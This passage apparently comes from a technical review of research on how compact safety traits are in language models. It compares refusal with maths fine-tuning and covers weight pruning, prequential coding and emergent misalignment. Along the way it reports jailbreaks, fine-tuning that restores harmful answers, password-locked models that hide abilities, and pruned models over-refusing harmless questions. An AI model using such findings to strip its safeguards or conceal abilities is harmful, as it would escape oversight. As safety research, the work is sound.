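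The deletion sharply reduced harmful answers under most jailbreaks. When the attack combined translated requests with a role-play instruction, harmfulness fell by more than 99% in all three models. The deletion was much less effective against some other attacks. When the attack was fine-tuning on harmless data, it lowered the harmfulness of Qwen2.5 32B only from 0.22 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1. When prompts contained 256 fabricated examples of the assistant complying, it lowered the harmfulness of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.43 to 0.24, but with 16 examples harmfulness was slightly higher after the deletion. The models mostly kept their general abilities. Instruction following dropped the most, partly because the models became too cautious and refused some harmless questions about money.

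Pruning did more than make the models more cautious. When Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal, the pruned models often answered harmful requests with repetitive nonsense. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so pruning had not removed the knowledge behind them.

Weights identified from one kind of harm also mattered for the others. For instance, deleting the weights identified from malware substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. We would expect this if a single mechanism served many harmful topics, and it is some of the best evidence for the compact view.

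Three controls support the result:

- Deleting random weights of the same sizes, from the same matrices, had almost no effect on harmfulness or on anything else.
- Deleting the next weights in the ranking reduced harmfulness less, especially in the two larger models.
- Deleting the weights behind factual recall, which Orgad and colleagues found with 1,000 trivia questions, damaged factual recall and harmful answers roughly in proportion. They could not remove one and keep the other.

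The factual recall control does test a non-safety ability, and its result favours the safety-specific hypothesis. But the comparison is not matched, because models use factual recall in nearly everything they do, including harmful answers, which score lower if they are vague. A better match would be another kind of response that covers many topics, such as poems.

The procedure also treated harmful generation and factual recall differently. It protected weights that matter for ordinary instructions, and Orgad and colleagues had filtered safety-related prompts out of those instructions. The procedure therefore protected ordinary abilities when they deleted harmful generation, but didn't protect harmful generation when they deleted factual recall. They accept that other abilities might be separable too.

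A change to a small number of weights can also be high-dimensional. Deleting 40,000 scattered weights can be a high-rank change, and 40,000 is far more than the $d_{90}$ of many ordinary tasks. The experiment shows that the model needs these weights to produce harmful answers, but it doesn't measure the smallest update that would start or stop those answers.

The same method casts doubt on one compact subspace for safety as a whole. If safety traits are compact, they seem to be compact separately. Deleting weights before fine-tuning on bad advice reduced emergent misalignment, often even when the weights had been identified from a different subject. But deleting the weights for harmful answers did not reduce it. Refusing, explaining harm, detecting harm and producing it also relied on largely different weights.

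Orgad and colleagues' comparison of models before and after alignment training is perhaps the best argument that safety has something to do with the compactness. They measured how much harmfulness they could remove while lowering trivia accuracy by at most 0.05. They removed 92.2% from the aligned Llama 3.1 8B and 47.5% from the version with only pretraining. They also followed OLMo 3 7B through its stages of training, with refusal disabled and an accuracy loss of up to 0.10 allowed. They could remove 38.5% of the harmfulness after supervised fine-tuning and 94.1% after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better responses over worse ones.

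So alignment training seems to gather the weights behind harmful answers into a smaller and more separable group. This comparison holds the behaviour fixed and varies the training, which avoids having to match one ability to another. However, the later stages of training change more than safety, as Orgad and colleagues acknowledge. Any behaviour might also become compact if developers train against it hard enough. Researchers could test this by using the same preference optimisation to train against a harmless habit, such as giving long answers, and checking whether the weights behind that habit become as easy to delete.

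## The view that all fine-tuning is low-dimensional

Someone who holds the generic hypothesis can accept nearly every result in favour of compact safety traits. One example or a rank-1 update may well restore refusal, but the same might be true of anything else a large pretrained model learns in fine-tuning. Aghajanyan and colleagues had already found that older text classifiers could learn to judge paraphrases in few dimensions. Since then, researchers have improved chat models at competition maths by training a few hundred parameters, and in one case 13. Others have compared the directions of safety and maths updates and found a lot of overlap. The maths results bear more directly on $R$ because they count dimensions, whereas the overlap results mostly concern whether safety is distinct.

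### Maths with thirteen parameters

Even rank-1 LoRA trains millions of numbers across a whole model. Morris and colleagues designed TinyLoRA to go lower. For each weight matrix $W$, it has four steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of $W$, keep only the $r$ strongest pieces, $U\Sigma V^\top$, and freeze them. Morris and colleagues used $r = 2$ in their main experiments.
2. Put a small $r \times r$ matrix $R_W$ between the frozen parts, so that the update is $U\Sigma R_W V^\top$. Training $R_W$ directly would take four numbers per matrix.
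3. Write $R_W$ as a weighted sum of fixed random matrices $P_i$, and train only the weights $v_1, \dots, v_u$.
4. Make many matrices across the network share the same $v$.

In symbols, TinyLoRA adds $U\Sigma R_W V^\top$ to $W$, where

$$R_W = v_1P_1 + \dots + v_uP_u.$$

In the extreme case, with $u = 1$ and every matrix sharing $v$, a single number scales one fixed, random change to the whole network. The seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model has 196 adapted matrices, seven in each of its 28 layers. Training 196 parameters therefore means one per matrix, and training 13 means one for about every 15 matrices.

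This is close to the random-subspace test behind $d_{90}$, except that the random directions lie within the strongest directions of the pretrained weights. Nothing in the set-up points towards maths, so this is a harder test than the 20-direction safety edit of Zhang and colleagues, who took their directions from a gradient that already pointed towards refusing.

Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning and rewarded only correct final answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B started at 76%. One trained parameter added about 4 points, 13 parameters brought the score to 91%, and 120 brought it to 95%. (Elsewhere in the paper the same model starts at 88.2%, which would leave a much smaller gain.)

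They then trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested on six maths benchmarks, several of them from competitions. These are the average scores, with the gap recovered in brackets:

| Model | Before | 196–252 parameters | 392–504 parameters | 100,352–129,024 parameters | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.7 | 45.0 (80%) | 46.1 (88%) | 46.9 (93%) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3 | 53.2 (87%) | 54.4 (95%) | 54.6 (96%) | 55.2 |
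| Qwen2.5 7B Math | 37.2 | 43.7 (29%) | 52.8 (70%) | 55.0 (80%) | 59.5 |

The number of parameters needed for maths depends heavily on the model. The ordinary 7B model recovered 66% of the gap with 13 parameters and passed 90% somewhere between 196 and 392. The 3B model was still at 82% with 8,064 parameters, and the maths-specialised 7B model had not reached 90% with 100,352. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because Morris and colleagues took the scores in the first and last columns from another team's paper.

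Larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trained parameters, so Morris and colleagues suggest that a handful might be enough to train trillion-weight models for many tasks. If that trend holds, small safety updates will become less surprising as models grow. The trend would also bias any comparison that measures a safety trait on a large model and its control on a small one.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's slimmed-down refusal update had about 303,000 parameters, hundreds of times more than the 7B model needed for maths. This difference doesn't show that refusal takes more dimensions, because they trained on written examples, which call for much larger updates than reinforcement learning does, and they weren't looking for the smallest update that would work. But an update this large isn't evidence that refusal takes unusually few dimensions either.

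Ordinary LoRA gives similar results. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used it to train a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model for about $9. The result was competitive with versions of the same model that other teams had produced by training every weight. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that LoRA can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at minimal ranks.

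Maths also has a counterpart to the refusal direction. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a layer's activations. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that trained steering vectors gave about the same maths gains as full reinforcement learning for nearly every pair of model and dataset. They fell clearly short in a few cases, such as Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, where LoRA closed the gap. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) finds that adding a vector at every layer can match full fine-tuning. No single-layer vector matched the full set when the model sampled its answers at random, but several did when it always chose the most likely next token. If one vector at one layer can produce the same maths gains as the full set, then refusal's dependence on a single direction no longer looks unusual.

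### Training on one maths problem

The one-example repair of refusal also has a parallel in maths. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time. Training on a single geometry problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave 73.6% on MATH500 and an average of 35.9%.

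Most of the problems Wang and colleagues tried raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more. The two weakest were a problem with a wrong answer in the key, which added 18 points, and one that was too hard for the model, which added 9. Training on the geometry problem also improved algebra. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen maths problem improves reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. So refusal is not the only behaviour that one example can shift across many topics.

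The parallel is weaker in the amount of computation used. Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and had the model answer each copy eight times. With the geometry problem, the model reached its best MATH500 score after 1,940 such steps, or about two million answers. Zhang and colleagues needed at most ten passes over one written refusal. Some of this difference comes from training with rewards instead of written answers.

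Neither one-example result measures dimension directly, but the maths result shows that needing only one example is not a reason to think safety is special.

### Had the models already practised?

Defenders of the safety-specific hypothesis can reply, with strong evidence, that maths took little training only because these models had already learned it. One of Wang and colleagues' best training problems asks for the speed of the wind on a sail, and the answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. Before any training on the problem, 57.8% of the model's sampled answers were already 12.7. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and trained the model only to vary its output, its MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points. They attribute much of the gain from some problems to the model learning the expected answer format. On Llama 3.2 3B, training on the sail problem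 added only 5 points, though training on all 1,209 problems added less.

Morris and colleagues offer a similar explanation for TinyLoRA. The knowledge needed for GSM8K may already be in the weights, so that fine-tuning only has to change the style of the answers, for example by making them longer. They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five parameters.

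*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested this more widely, with ten models from four families, and scored MATH-500 on answers sampled at random. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B gained 6.9 points with 4 parameters and 16.9 with 256, compared with 28.5 from LoRA with 81 million. So 256 parameters recovered about 59% of LoRA's gain, well short of what Morris and colleagues found for the instruction-tuned version. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B gained at most 1.9 points with 4 parameters or fewer.

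These models differed greatly in how well they could already solve the training problems. Early in training, 42% of the Qwen model's answers were correct, against 1% to 3% for the other three. This could mean that the three weaker models need more dimensions, or only that reinforcement learning had too little training signal. If all four of a model's attempts at a problem earn the same reward, they provide no training signal, and for these models that happened 90% to 97% of the time.

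Kulkarni and colleagues also ran a search that needs no gradient. It scores one parameter setting at a time and uses a statistical model to choose the next, so every attempt informs the search. On the three weaker models it found almost nothing, about the same as reinforcement learning. The search covered only a limited range around the starting point, but this result makes it less likely that a lack of reward was the only problem.

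Their most telling result for the practice explanation may come from comparing two ways of choosing the model's next token. After reinforcement learning on the MATH training set with 4 parameters, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 7.5 points, from 43.5%. When it always chose the most likely next token, its accuracy was 64.0% before training and 63.9% after. Training those 4 parameters seems to have made the model more reliably give the answers it already favoured, without raising its best accuracy.

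This counts against treating maths as a new skill, but it does little for the safety-specific hypothesis. A chat model that has lost its refusals was trained to refuse at least as thoroughly as Qwen was trained in maths. If prior training explains why maths needs only a low-dimensional change, it can explain the same for refusal. The maths results would then favour an explanation by prior ability and give no reason to think that safety itself matters.

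### Where safety updates lie

The other half of the generic case is that safety updates occupy no place of their own. Ponkshe and colleagues supply most of the evidence. Their candidate safety subspace is spanned by the $k$ strongest singular directions of the alignment difference (aligned weights minus base weights), which form the columns of a matrix $U_k$. The matrix $P_k = U_kU_k^\top$ then projects onto that subspace. They can split any later fine-tuning update $\Delta$ into two parts:

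$$\Delta_\parallel = P_k\Delta, \qquad \Delta_\perp = (I - P_k)\Delta.$$

The parallel projection keeps only the part inside the candidate subspace, and the orthogonal projection removes that part. The energy-kept ratio is the share of the update's squared size that the parallel projection preserves:

$$\mathcal{E}_k(\Delta) = \frac{\lVert P_k\Delta\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2}.$$

They used two controls of the same dimension. One used $k$ randomly chosen singular directions of the alignment difference instead of the strongest $k$, and the other used directions from a random matrix. The five models were Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights.

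The energy-kept ratio grew in proportion to $k$ and was the same for the candidate subspace and both controls. But the strongest directions usually changed behaviour more than random ones, so energy is a poor guide to behaviour. A few directions that matter only for safety could leave the ratio almost unchanged. The equal ratios for maths and harmful updates are therefore weaker evidence against a safety subspace than they appear.

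The behavioural scores are more informative. Ponkshe and colleagues measured maths by accuracy on GSM8K, and harm by having a judge model rate answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. Converted to gap recovered, their scores with a quarter of the directions are:

| Model | Maths, strongest directions | Maths, random choice | Harm, strongest directions | Harm, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
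| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

The strongest alignment directions amplified harmful training in all five models and maths training in four, which is the basis for the conclusion that these directions reflect general learning. But in the three largest models, choosing the strongest directions helped harmful training noticeably more than maths training. For Llama 2 7B, the figure for harm rose from 10% to 36%, while the figure for maths rose from 30% to 40%. This difference might be a modest safety-specific effect. It might also be noise, because the maths scores have only two decimal places and full maths training raised that model's accuracy by just 0.10, so a change of 0.01 is a tenth of the whole gap.

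The maths and harmful fine-tuning runs differ in length and scoring, so maths isn't a matched control here. The maths set had 20,000 examples and the harmful set 4,000. With one pass through the data and 32 examples per update, that is about 625 training steps against 125. The harm score rises when an answer goes from a refusal to half-hearted help, but accuracy stays the same when a solution goes from hopeless to nearly right. Recovering 35% of the gap in one score may therefore reflect a different amount of behaviour change than recovering 35% of the gap in the other.

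This wouldn't measure $R$ even if the data and scoring matched perfectly, because the projection only reduces updates that ordinary training has already made. The table shows that a quarter of the directions, or 1,024 for a matrix of width 4,096, recovered less than half of either gap. Yet LoRA, which limits the rank from the start, can shift refusal at rank 1.

### How much room is left for a safety component

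To compare updates without choosing a candidate subspace first, Ponkshe and colleagues used a measure called mode subspace overlap. For each of two updates, they keep the fewest singular directions that hold a chosen share of its energy. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ contain those directions, $k_1$ and $k_2$ in number, then

$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}.$$

The score reaches 1 when the smaller subspace lies entirely within the larger, and two random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space average $\max(k_1, k_2)/d$.

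Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. The maths update overlapped most with the harmful update in the ordinary aligned models, and with the safety update in models trained only on safe responses; these were the closest pairs in each case. The pattern in aligned models held at every layer, and the results held in a Llama model that Ponkshe and colleagues aligned with a different method. If safety had a large region of its own, safety and harmful updates should overlap there, so this is good evidence against such a region.

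This overlap is much weaker evidence against a small safety component than against a large one. Suppose that each update has 100 main directions. The maths and harmful updates share 45 directions that matter for learning in general. The alignment and harmful updates share 40 general directions and 3 more that affect only safety. The overlaps are 0.45 and 0.43, so the maths and harmful updates look more similar even though a three-dimensional safety component exists. The measure counts all the main directions equally, so a few important ones can easily have little effect on the result.

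Ponkshe and colleagues accept something like this, saying that their results are compatible with single directions that strongly control refusal in a particular model. But they reject the idea of a stable subspace that encodes only safety and can be edited without affecting other abilities.

Researchers are still developing defences under both assumptions. *SafeAnchor* (2026) reports that the sensitivity of safe behaviour to LoRA's parameters falls sharply after the first few directions, and concludes that safety has a low-rank subspace. This would favour the safety-specific hypothesis only if the same calculation for maths showed a slower decline. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accepts that safety is entangled with general learning, and proposes rewriting the weights to separate the parts critical to safety from those that adapt to new tasks.

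### Emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which behaviour spreads most to prompts that resemble the training data. It had seemed to need a special explanation because it spreads from one narrow subject to many others.

They tested this in 12 combinations of model and dataset, using insecure code and three kinds of bad advice. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the centre of the training prompts in the model's activations. After fine-tuning, a judge model rated how evil the answers were. Prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evil rating averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The same calculation on the models before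 fine-tuning gave −0.07.

The relationship for individual prompts is probably weaker than −0.73, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from each model's best layer. In the three advice datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended and so left more room for harmful answers. The insecure-code dataset did not have this problem and showed the same trend.

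Format mattered as well as subject. Li and colleagues found that presenting the same content as code rather than advice produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. They also found that different datasets don't always lead to the same misaligned direction. In an Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.3%.

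This counts against one universal direction for bad behaviour, though each dataset might still need only one direction of its own. In a Qwen model, training on unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, gave a direction with a similarity of 0.80 to the one from bad medical advice. The shared direction may therefore represent something broader than misalignment, perhaps a tendency to give answers that most people would reject.

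Ordinary generalisation thus explains fairly well where emergent misalignment appears, at least after supervised fine-tuning, the only kind Li and colleagues tried. It doesn't explain why a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause the misalignment, because distance from the training data doesn't indicate the number of dimensions.

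## The view that prior ability, not safety, sets the cost

A rank-1 adapter may be enough to cause emergent misalignment because the model could already write bad advice before fine-tuning. The third view extends this reasoning to every trait and skill. It holds that fine-tuning needs few dimensions to elicit something the model can already do, and many to teach it something it can't. Refusal would then take few dimensions for the same reason that maths did in the Qwen models.

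A regression makes the claim precise. For many behaviours in one model, suppose that

$$\log_{10} d_{90} = a + bA + cS,$$

where $A$ is the model's prior ability on a scale from 0 to 1, measured before fine-tuning, and $S$ is 1 for safety traits and 0 for everything else. On the third view, $b$ is clearly negative and $c$ is zero, so the safety label stops mattering once prior ability is held fixed. The safety-specific hypothesis says that $c$ is negative. The generic hypothesis also puts $c$ at zero, but makes no prediction about $b$.

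If a safety trait and its control have the same $A$, then $R = 10^{-c}$. Otherwise, the difference in $A$ also affects $R$. For example, with $b = -2$ and $c = 0$, comparing refusal at $A = 0.9$ with an arithmetic skill at $A = 0.2$ would give $R = 10^{1.4}$, or about 25. Most of the evidence for the third view concerns $b$, and most of it comes from studies of skills.

### How few parameters elicitation takes

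*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover half the performance gap, but recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. The result held across task formats, model families and model sizes, and in reasoning models. These counts are upper bounds on the number needed.

A logistic curve fits the relationship between parameters and gap recovered. Since the number of trained parameters, $n$, covers several orders of magnitude, it is convenient to write such a curve in terms of $\log_{10} n$:

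$$G(n) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\log_{10} n - m)}}.$$

At the midpoint $m$, $10^m$ parameters recover half the gap. The slope $k$ controls how quickly further parameters recover the rest. Suppose that 100 parameters recover 50% and 10,000 recover 95%, in line with the reported ranges. Then $m = 2$ and $k = \ln(19)/2$, or about 1.47. This curve gives 19% at 10 parameters, 81% at 1,000, and 90% at about 3,100.

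Prior ability could change the midpoint, the slope or both. If a safety trait and its control have the same slope, $R$ is the same at every level of recovery. But if both have a midpoint of 100 parameters and the safety trait's slope is twice as steep, $R$ is 1 when half the gap is recovered and 5.6 when 90% is. An experimenter who measures only $d_{90}$ would miss this change in $R$, so it is better to fit the whole curve.

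A good logistic fit does not show that the model already had the ability, because teaching it a new one might produce a curve of the same shape, only further to the right. To test the third view, researchers also need cases where they know the model lacked the ability.

### Counting the bits that training adds

Donoway and colleagues count bits rather than parameters, because one parameter can carry a lot of information or almost none. To illustrate their method, prequential coding, suppose Alice has a set of prompts with the correct answers, and Bob has only the prompts. They have identical copies of a model and have agreed on exactly how to train it.

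Alice sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions. An answer with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Both then train their copies of the model on that example, which keeps the copies identical, and Alice sends the next answer. The total number of bits is the description length of the answers.

Some of those bits describe details that even the finished model can't predict in new examples. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts them:

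$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right].$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. EDL is the area between the loss curve from the first pass through the data and a horizontal line at the final test loss.

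Imagine two models that each train on 500 examples, in five batches of 100. These invented figures give the average loss per answer in bits, just before the model trains on each batch. (Training logs usually give the loss in nats, which one converts to bits by dividing by 0.693.)

| Model | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 | Final test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already has the ability | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
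| Lacks the ability | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

For the first model, Alice sends $100 \times 3.3 = 330$ bits. Subtracting $500 \times 0.2 = 100$ leaves an EDL of 230 bits. For the second, she sends 770 bits, so the EDL is 670. The second model absorbed nearly three times as much information, but you can't see this from scores taken before and after training, because both models start and finish with the same loss.

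EDL does not count pure memorisation. A model that memorises random answers gets no better at predicting new ones, so its EDL stays near zero. Donoway and colleagues report that this happened when they shuffled the labels in real training data.

They also use a toy model to show why one example can be enough for elicitation. Suppose a model has eight equally likely ways of responding, each giving a different answer to some prompt. One example then identifies the right way of responding and supplies $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If a damaged chat model only has to learn whether to refuse or comply, a single bit might be enough. That would explain the one-example repair of refusal without appealing to safety.

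### The signatures of elicitation and teaching

In elicitation, EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows, because later examples add less and less. In teaching, it may rise first. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a task made up of $K$ concepts. Each training example shows one concept at random, and knowing a concept saves $\Delta$ bits whenever it comes up. If $u = n/K$ is the average number of examples per concept, the expected EDL per example is

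$$\Delta\left(\frac{1 - e^{-u}}{u} - e^{-u}\right).$$

With 100 concepts, this is about $0.05\Delta$ after 10 examples, peaks at $0.30\Delta$ after about 179, and falls to $0.10\Delta$ after 1,000. The first few examples add little because a model that has learned only a few concepts still fails on most new examples.

Donoway and colleagues report that both patterns appear in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. *Bits That Count* also covers reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In the most useful experiment, the researchers changed what the model already knew and kept the target task the same. When they taught a model multiplication first, the target task switched from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern.

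A small adapter does clearly worse than full fine-tuning above a certain number of bits of information per trained parameter. Teaching multiplication first also lowered this threshold by a factor of about 10 to 100. The threshold is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and more than 1 for teaching.

The experiment is good causal evidence that prior ability changes what fine-tuning has to do. But the lower threshold means that elicitation needs more parameters per bit, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about dimensions. An elicitation task that takes 100 bits at a threshold of 0.05 needs about 2,000 parameters, while a teaching task that takes 5,000 bits at a threshold of 1 needs about 5,000. The teaching task takes 50 times as much information but only 2.5 times as many parameters. So the finding that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information doesn't imply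 that it takes orders of magnitude fewer dimensions.

The reason for the low elicitation threshold is unclear. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) finds that full fine-tuning can store about 3.95 bits per parameter. If adapters have a similar capacity, they fall behind on elicitation tasks long before they are full. Perhaps a very small set of parameters can store the information but can't move the model in the right direction.

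EDL could also understate how much a model must learn to acquire a safety trait, for two reasons. First, a rule contributes to EDL in proportion to how often it applies. If 1% of the prompts are harmful and learning to refuse them saves 3 bits each time, refusal contributes only 0.03 bits per example. Second, models learn a fixed format quickly, and refusals often open with a stock phrase. For skills, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, not its format. This is harder for refusal, because the opening phrase is often what shows that the model has refused.

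### Data, adapters and prompts as programs

Results about few examples, few parameters and short prompts use different units. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert all of them into program lengths. The hypothesis in the title is that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining, and that later training mostly brings it out. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

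$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The task $T$ consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs, and $\delta$ is the target score. $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model's weights $\theta$, which don't count towards its length. $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the length in bits of the shortest such program that reaches the target score.

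No one can compute this minimum in general, but any program that works gives an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs in three ways. Some contained a few training examples and code to fine-tune the model on them. The examples were compressed with the model's own predictions, much as Alice compresses her answers. Other programs contained the weights of a finished adapter, usually at 16 bits per weight. The rest contained a compressed prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. Neither the effort spent finding a program nor standard software libraries counted toward its length.

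Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, small datasets at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest. A program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, raised the pretrained Olmo3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without help, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Most of that program was probably code, since the script for prompting takes 3,704 bits and the one for training on examples takes 2,832. That leaves at most about 1,500 bits for the prompt or examples.

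The comparison between stages of training is most relevant to the third view. With randomly initialised weights, no program got Olmo3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. With pretrained weights, the best score was 67.6%, which took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. For instruction following, the pretrained model needed 25 million bits to reach its best score, while about 10,000 were again enough after post-training. The pretrained SmolLM3 3B's maths score levelled off only at 50 billion bits, about the size of the model itself.

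So the program needed for the same task can be several hundred times shorter, depending on what the model has learned beforehand. The true difference may be smaller, because all these lengths are upper bounds and someone might find a shorter program for the pretrained models. The post-training data for both models also included the training sets for these two tasks, so the programs may be short because the models had already trained on the tasks.

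That case does apply to refusal, though, because chat models have already trained on refusals. The third view predicts that restoring refusal in a damaged chat model should be much easier than producing it in a pretrained model that has never trained to refuse. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test refusal or any other safety trait, but they suggest using task complexity to measure how much easier an unsafe task becomes when a developer releases a model's weights.

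### Compressing a finished adapter

Another way to estimate the useful information in an update is to train it normally and see how much of it one can throw away. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, trained LoRA adapters and then stored them at lower and lower precision. To get below one bit per number, they also removed some of the adapter's directions. They loaded each compressed adapter back into the model, without retraining, and measured the share of the improvement that survived:

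$$\mathrm{Retain}(r) = \frac{L_0 - L_r}{L_0 - L_{\text{raw}}}.$$

$L_0$ is the original model's loss on new examples, $L_{\text{raw}}$ is the loss with the full adapter, and $L_r$ is the loss with the adapter compressed to $r$ bits per number. If these are 1.00, 0.60 and 0.63, the compressed adapter keeps 0.37/0.40 = 92.5% of the full adapter's gain. The behavioural rate is the smallest $r$ that keeps at least 90% of that gain.

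David and colleagues' main result is that this rate depends on the combination of dataset and model. They compared three datasets across seven models. Tagging items in financial reports had the lowest rate in six models, but maths had a lower rate in Qwen2.5 7B. A statistic computed from the data and the model before training ranked datasets fairly well within the two models they used to develop it, but failed on others. There is therefore no single rate for learning maths to compare with the rate for learning to refuse.

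The dependence on the model fits the third view, but its direction is surprising. Keeping the maths gain took 0.41 bits per number in Qwen2.5 7B and 1.03 in its maths-specialised sibling, which presumably already knew more maths. In Morris and colleagues' results with a few hundred parameters, the specialised model also recovered less of its gap than the ordinary one. Specialised training may have already brought out the easy improvements, so that what remained was closer to teaching the model something new. If so, $A$ has to measure prior ability at the particular behaviour that fine-tuning adds, and general competence in the subject is a poor substitute.

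Like stable rank, the behavioural rate describes the update that ordinary training made, so it can be far higher than the behaviour requires. A rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5 7B has about 40 million parameters, which at 0.41 bits each take up roughly two megabytes. Yet Vergara-Browne and colleagues got a large maths gain in Olmo3 32B from half a kilobyte.

The rate also depends mostly on how far one can shrink the update before the gain disappears. Let $\alpha_{90}$ be the smallest factor that can multiply the update while keeping 90% of the gain, and let $\gamma$ be the factor by which one-bit storage shrinks the update. David and colleagues found that the rate is close to $\alpha_{90}/\gamma$, with a typical error of 0.07 bits in 42 adapters. If $\alpha_{90} = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, the rate is about 0.5. A team that trains refusal for much longer than necessary could therefore get a low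 rate only because the update overshot.

Their most striking experiment tests whether maths ability can be broken and restored as safety can. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on maths problems with correct final answers but explanations taken from other problems. Its GSM8K score fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the harmful adapter, with no further training, raised the score to 82.9%. Much of the recovery came from shrinking the update, which moves the model back towards its original weights, but the final score was higher than the original. So maths performance can also collapse after bad fine-tuning while the underlying ability survives, and a simple change can restore it.

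### Is "latent" just another word for cheap?

The third view risks becoming circular. If researchers conclude that an ability was latent because it took only 100 parameters to bring out, they can't then explain the small number by saying the ability was latent. Any result would fit the view, because they could always reclassify a behaviour that took many parameters as one the model had lacked. Scores from before fine-tuning don't fully solve the problem, since a model can score the same whether it has a latent ability or lacks it.

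The solution is to measure prior ability another way before counting parameters or bits. Researchers can control what the model has learned, as in the multiplication experiment, or train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) finds that fine-tuning such models on 512 examples isn't much better at recovering the ability than fine-tuning them on 4. For an existing model, researchers can search for prompts that bring out the behaviour. The search can miss prompts that work, so failing to find one is weaker evidence than finding one.

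A prompt search is partly tied to cost, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues count a prompt as a kind of program. If a short prompt brings out a behaviour, the behaviour's task complexity is low by definition. Fine-tuning might still need many parameters to bring out the same behaviour, so the third view could be wrong about the number of parameters needed.

### Safety traits with a known starting point

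In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to safety traits. They trained a random fraction of the available parameters on blatant examples of a behaviour, usually for 100 steps. A judge model then scored how strongly the behaviour appeared in new answers. They divided that score by the score after training all the parameters for the same number of steps.

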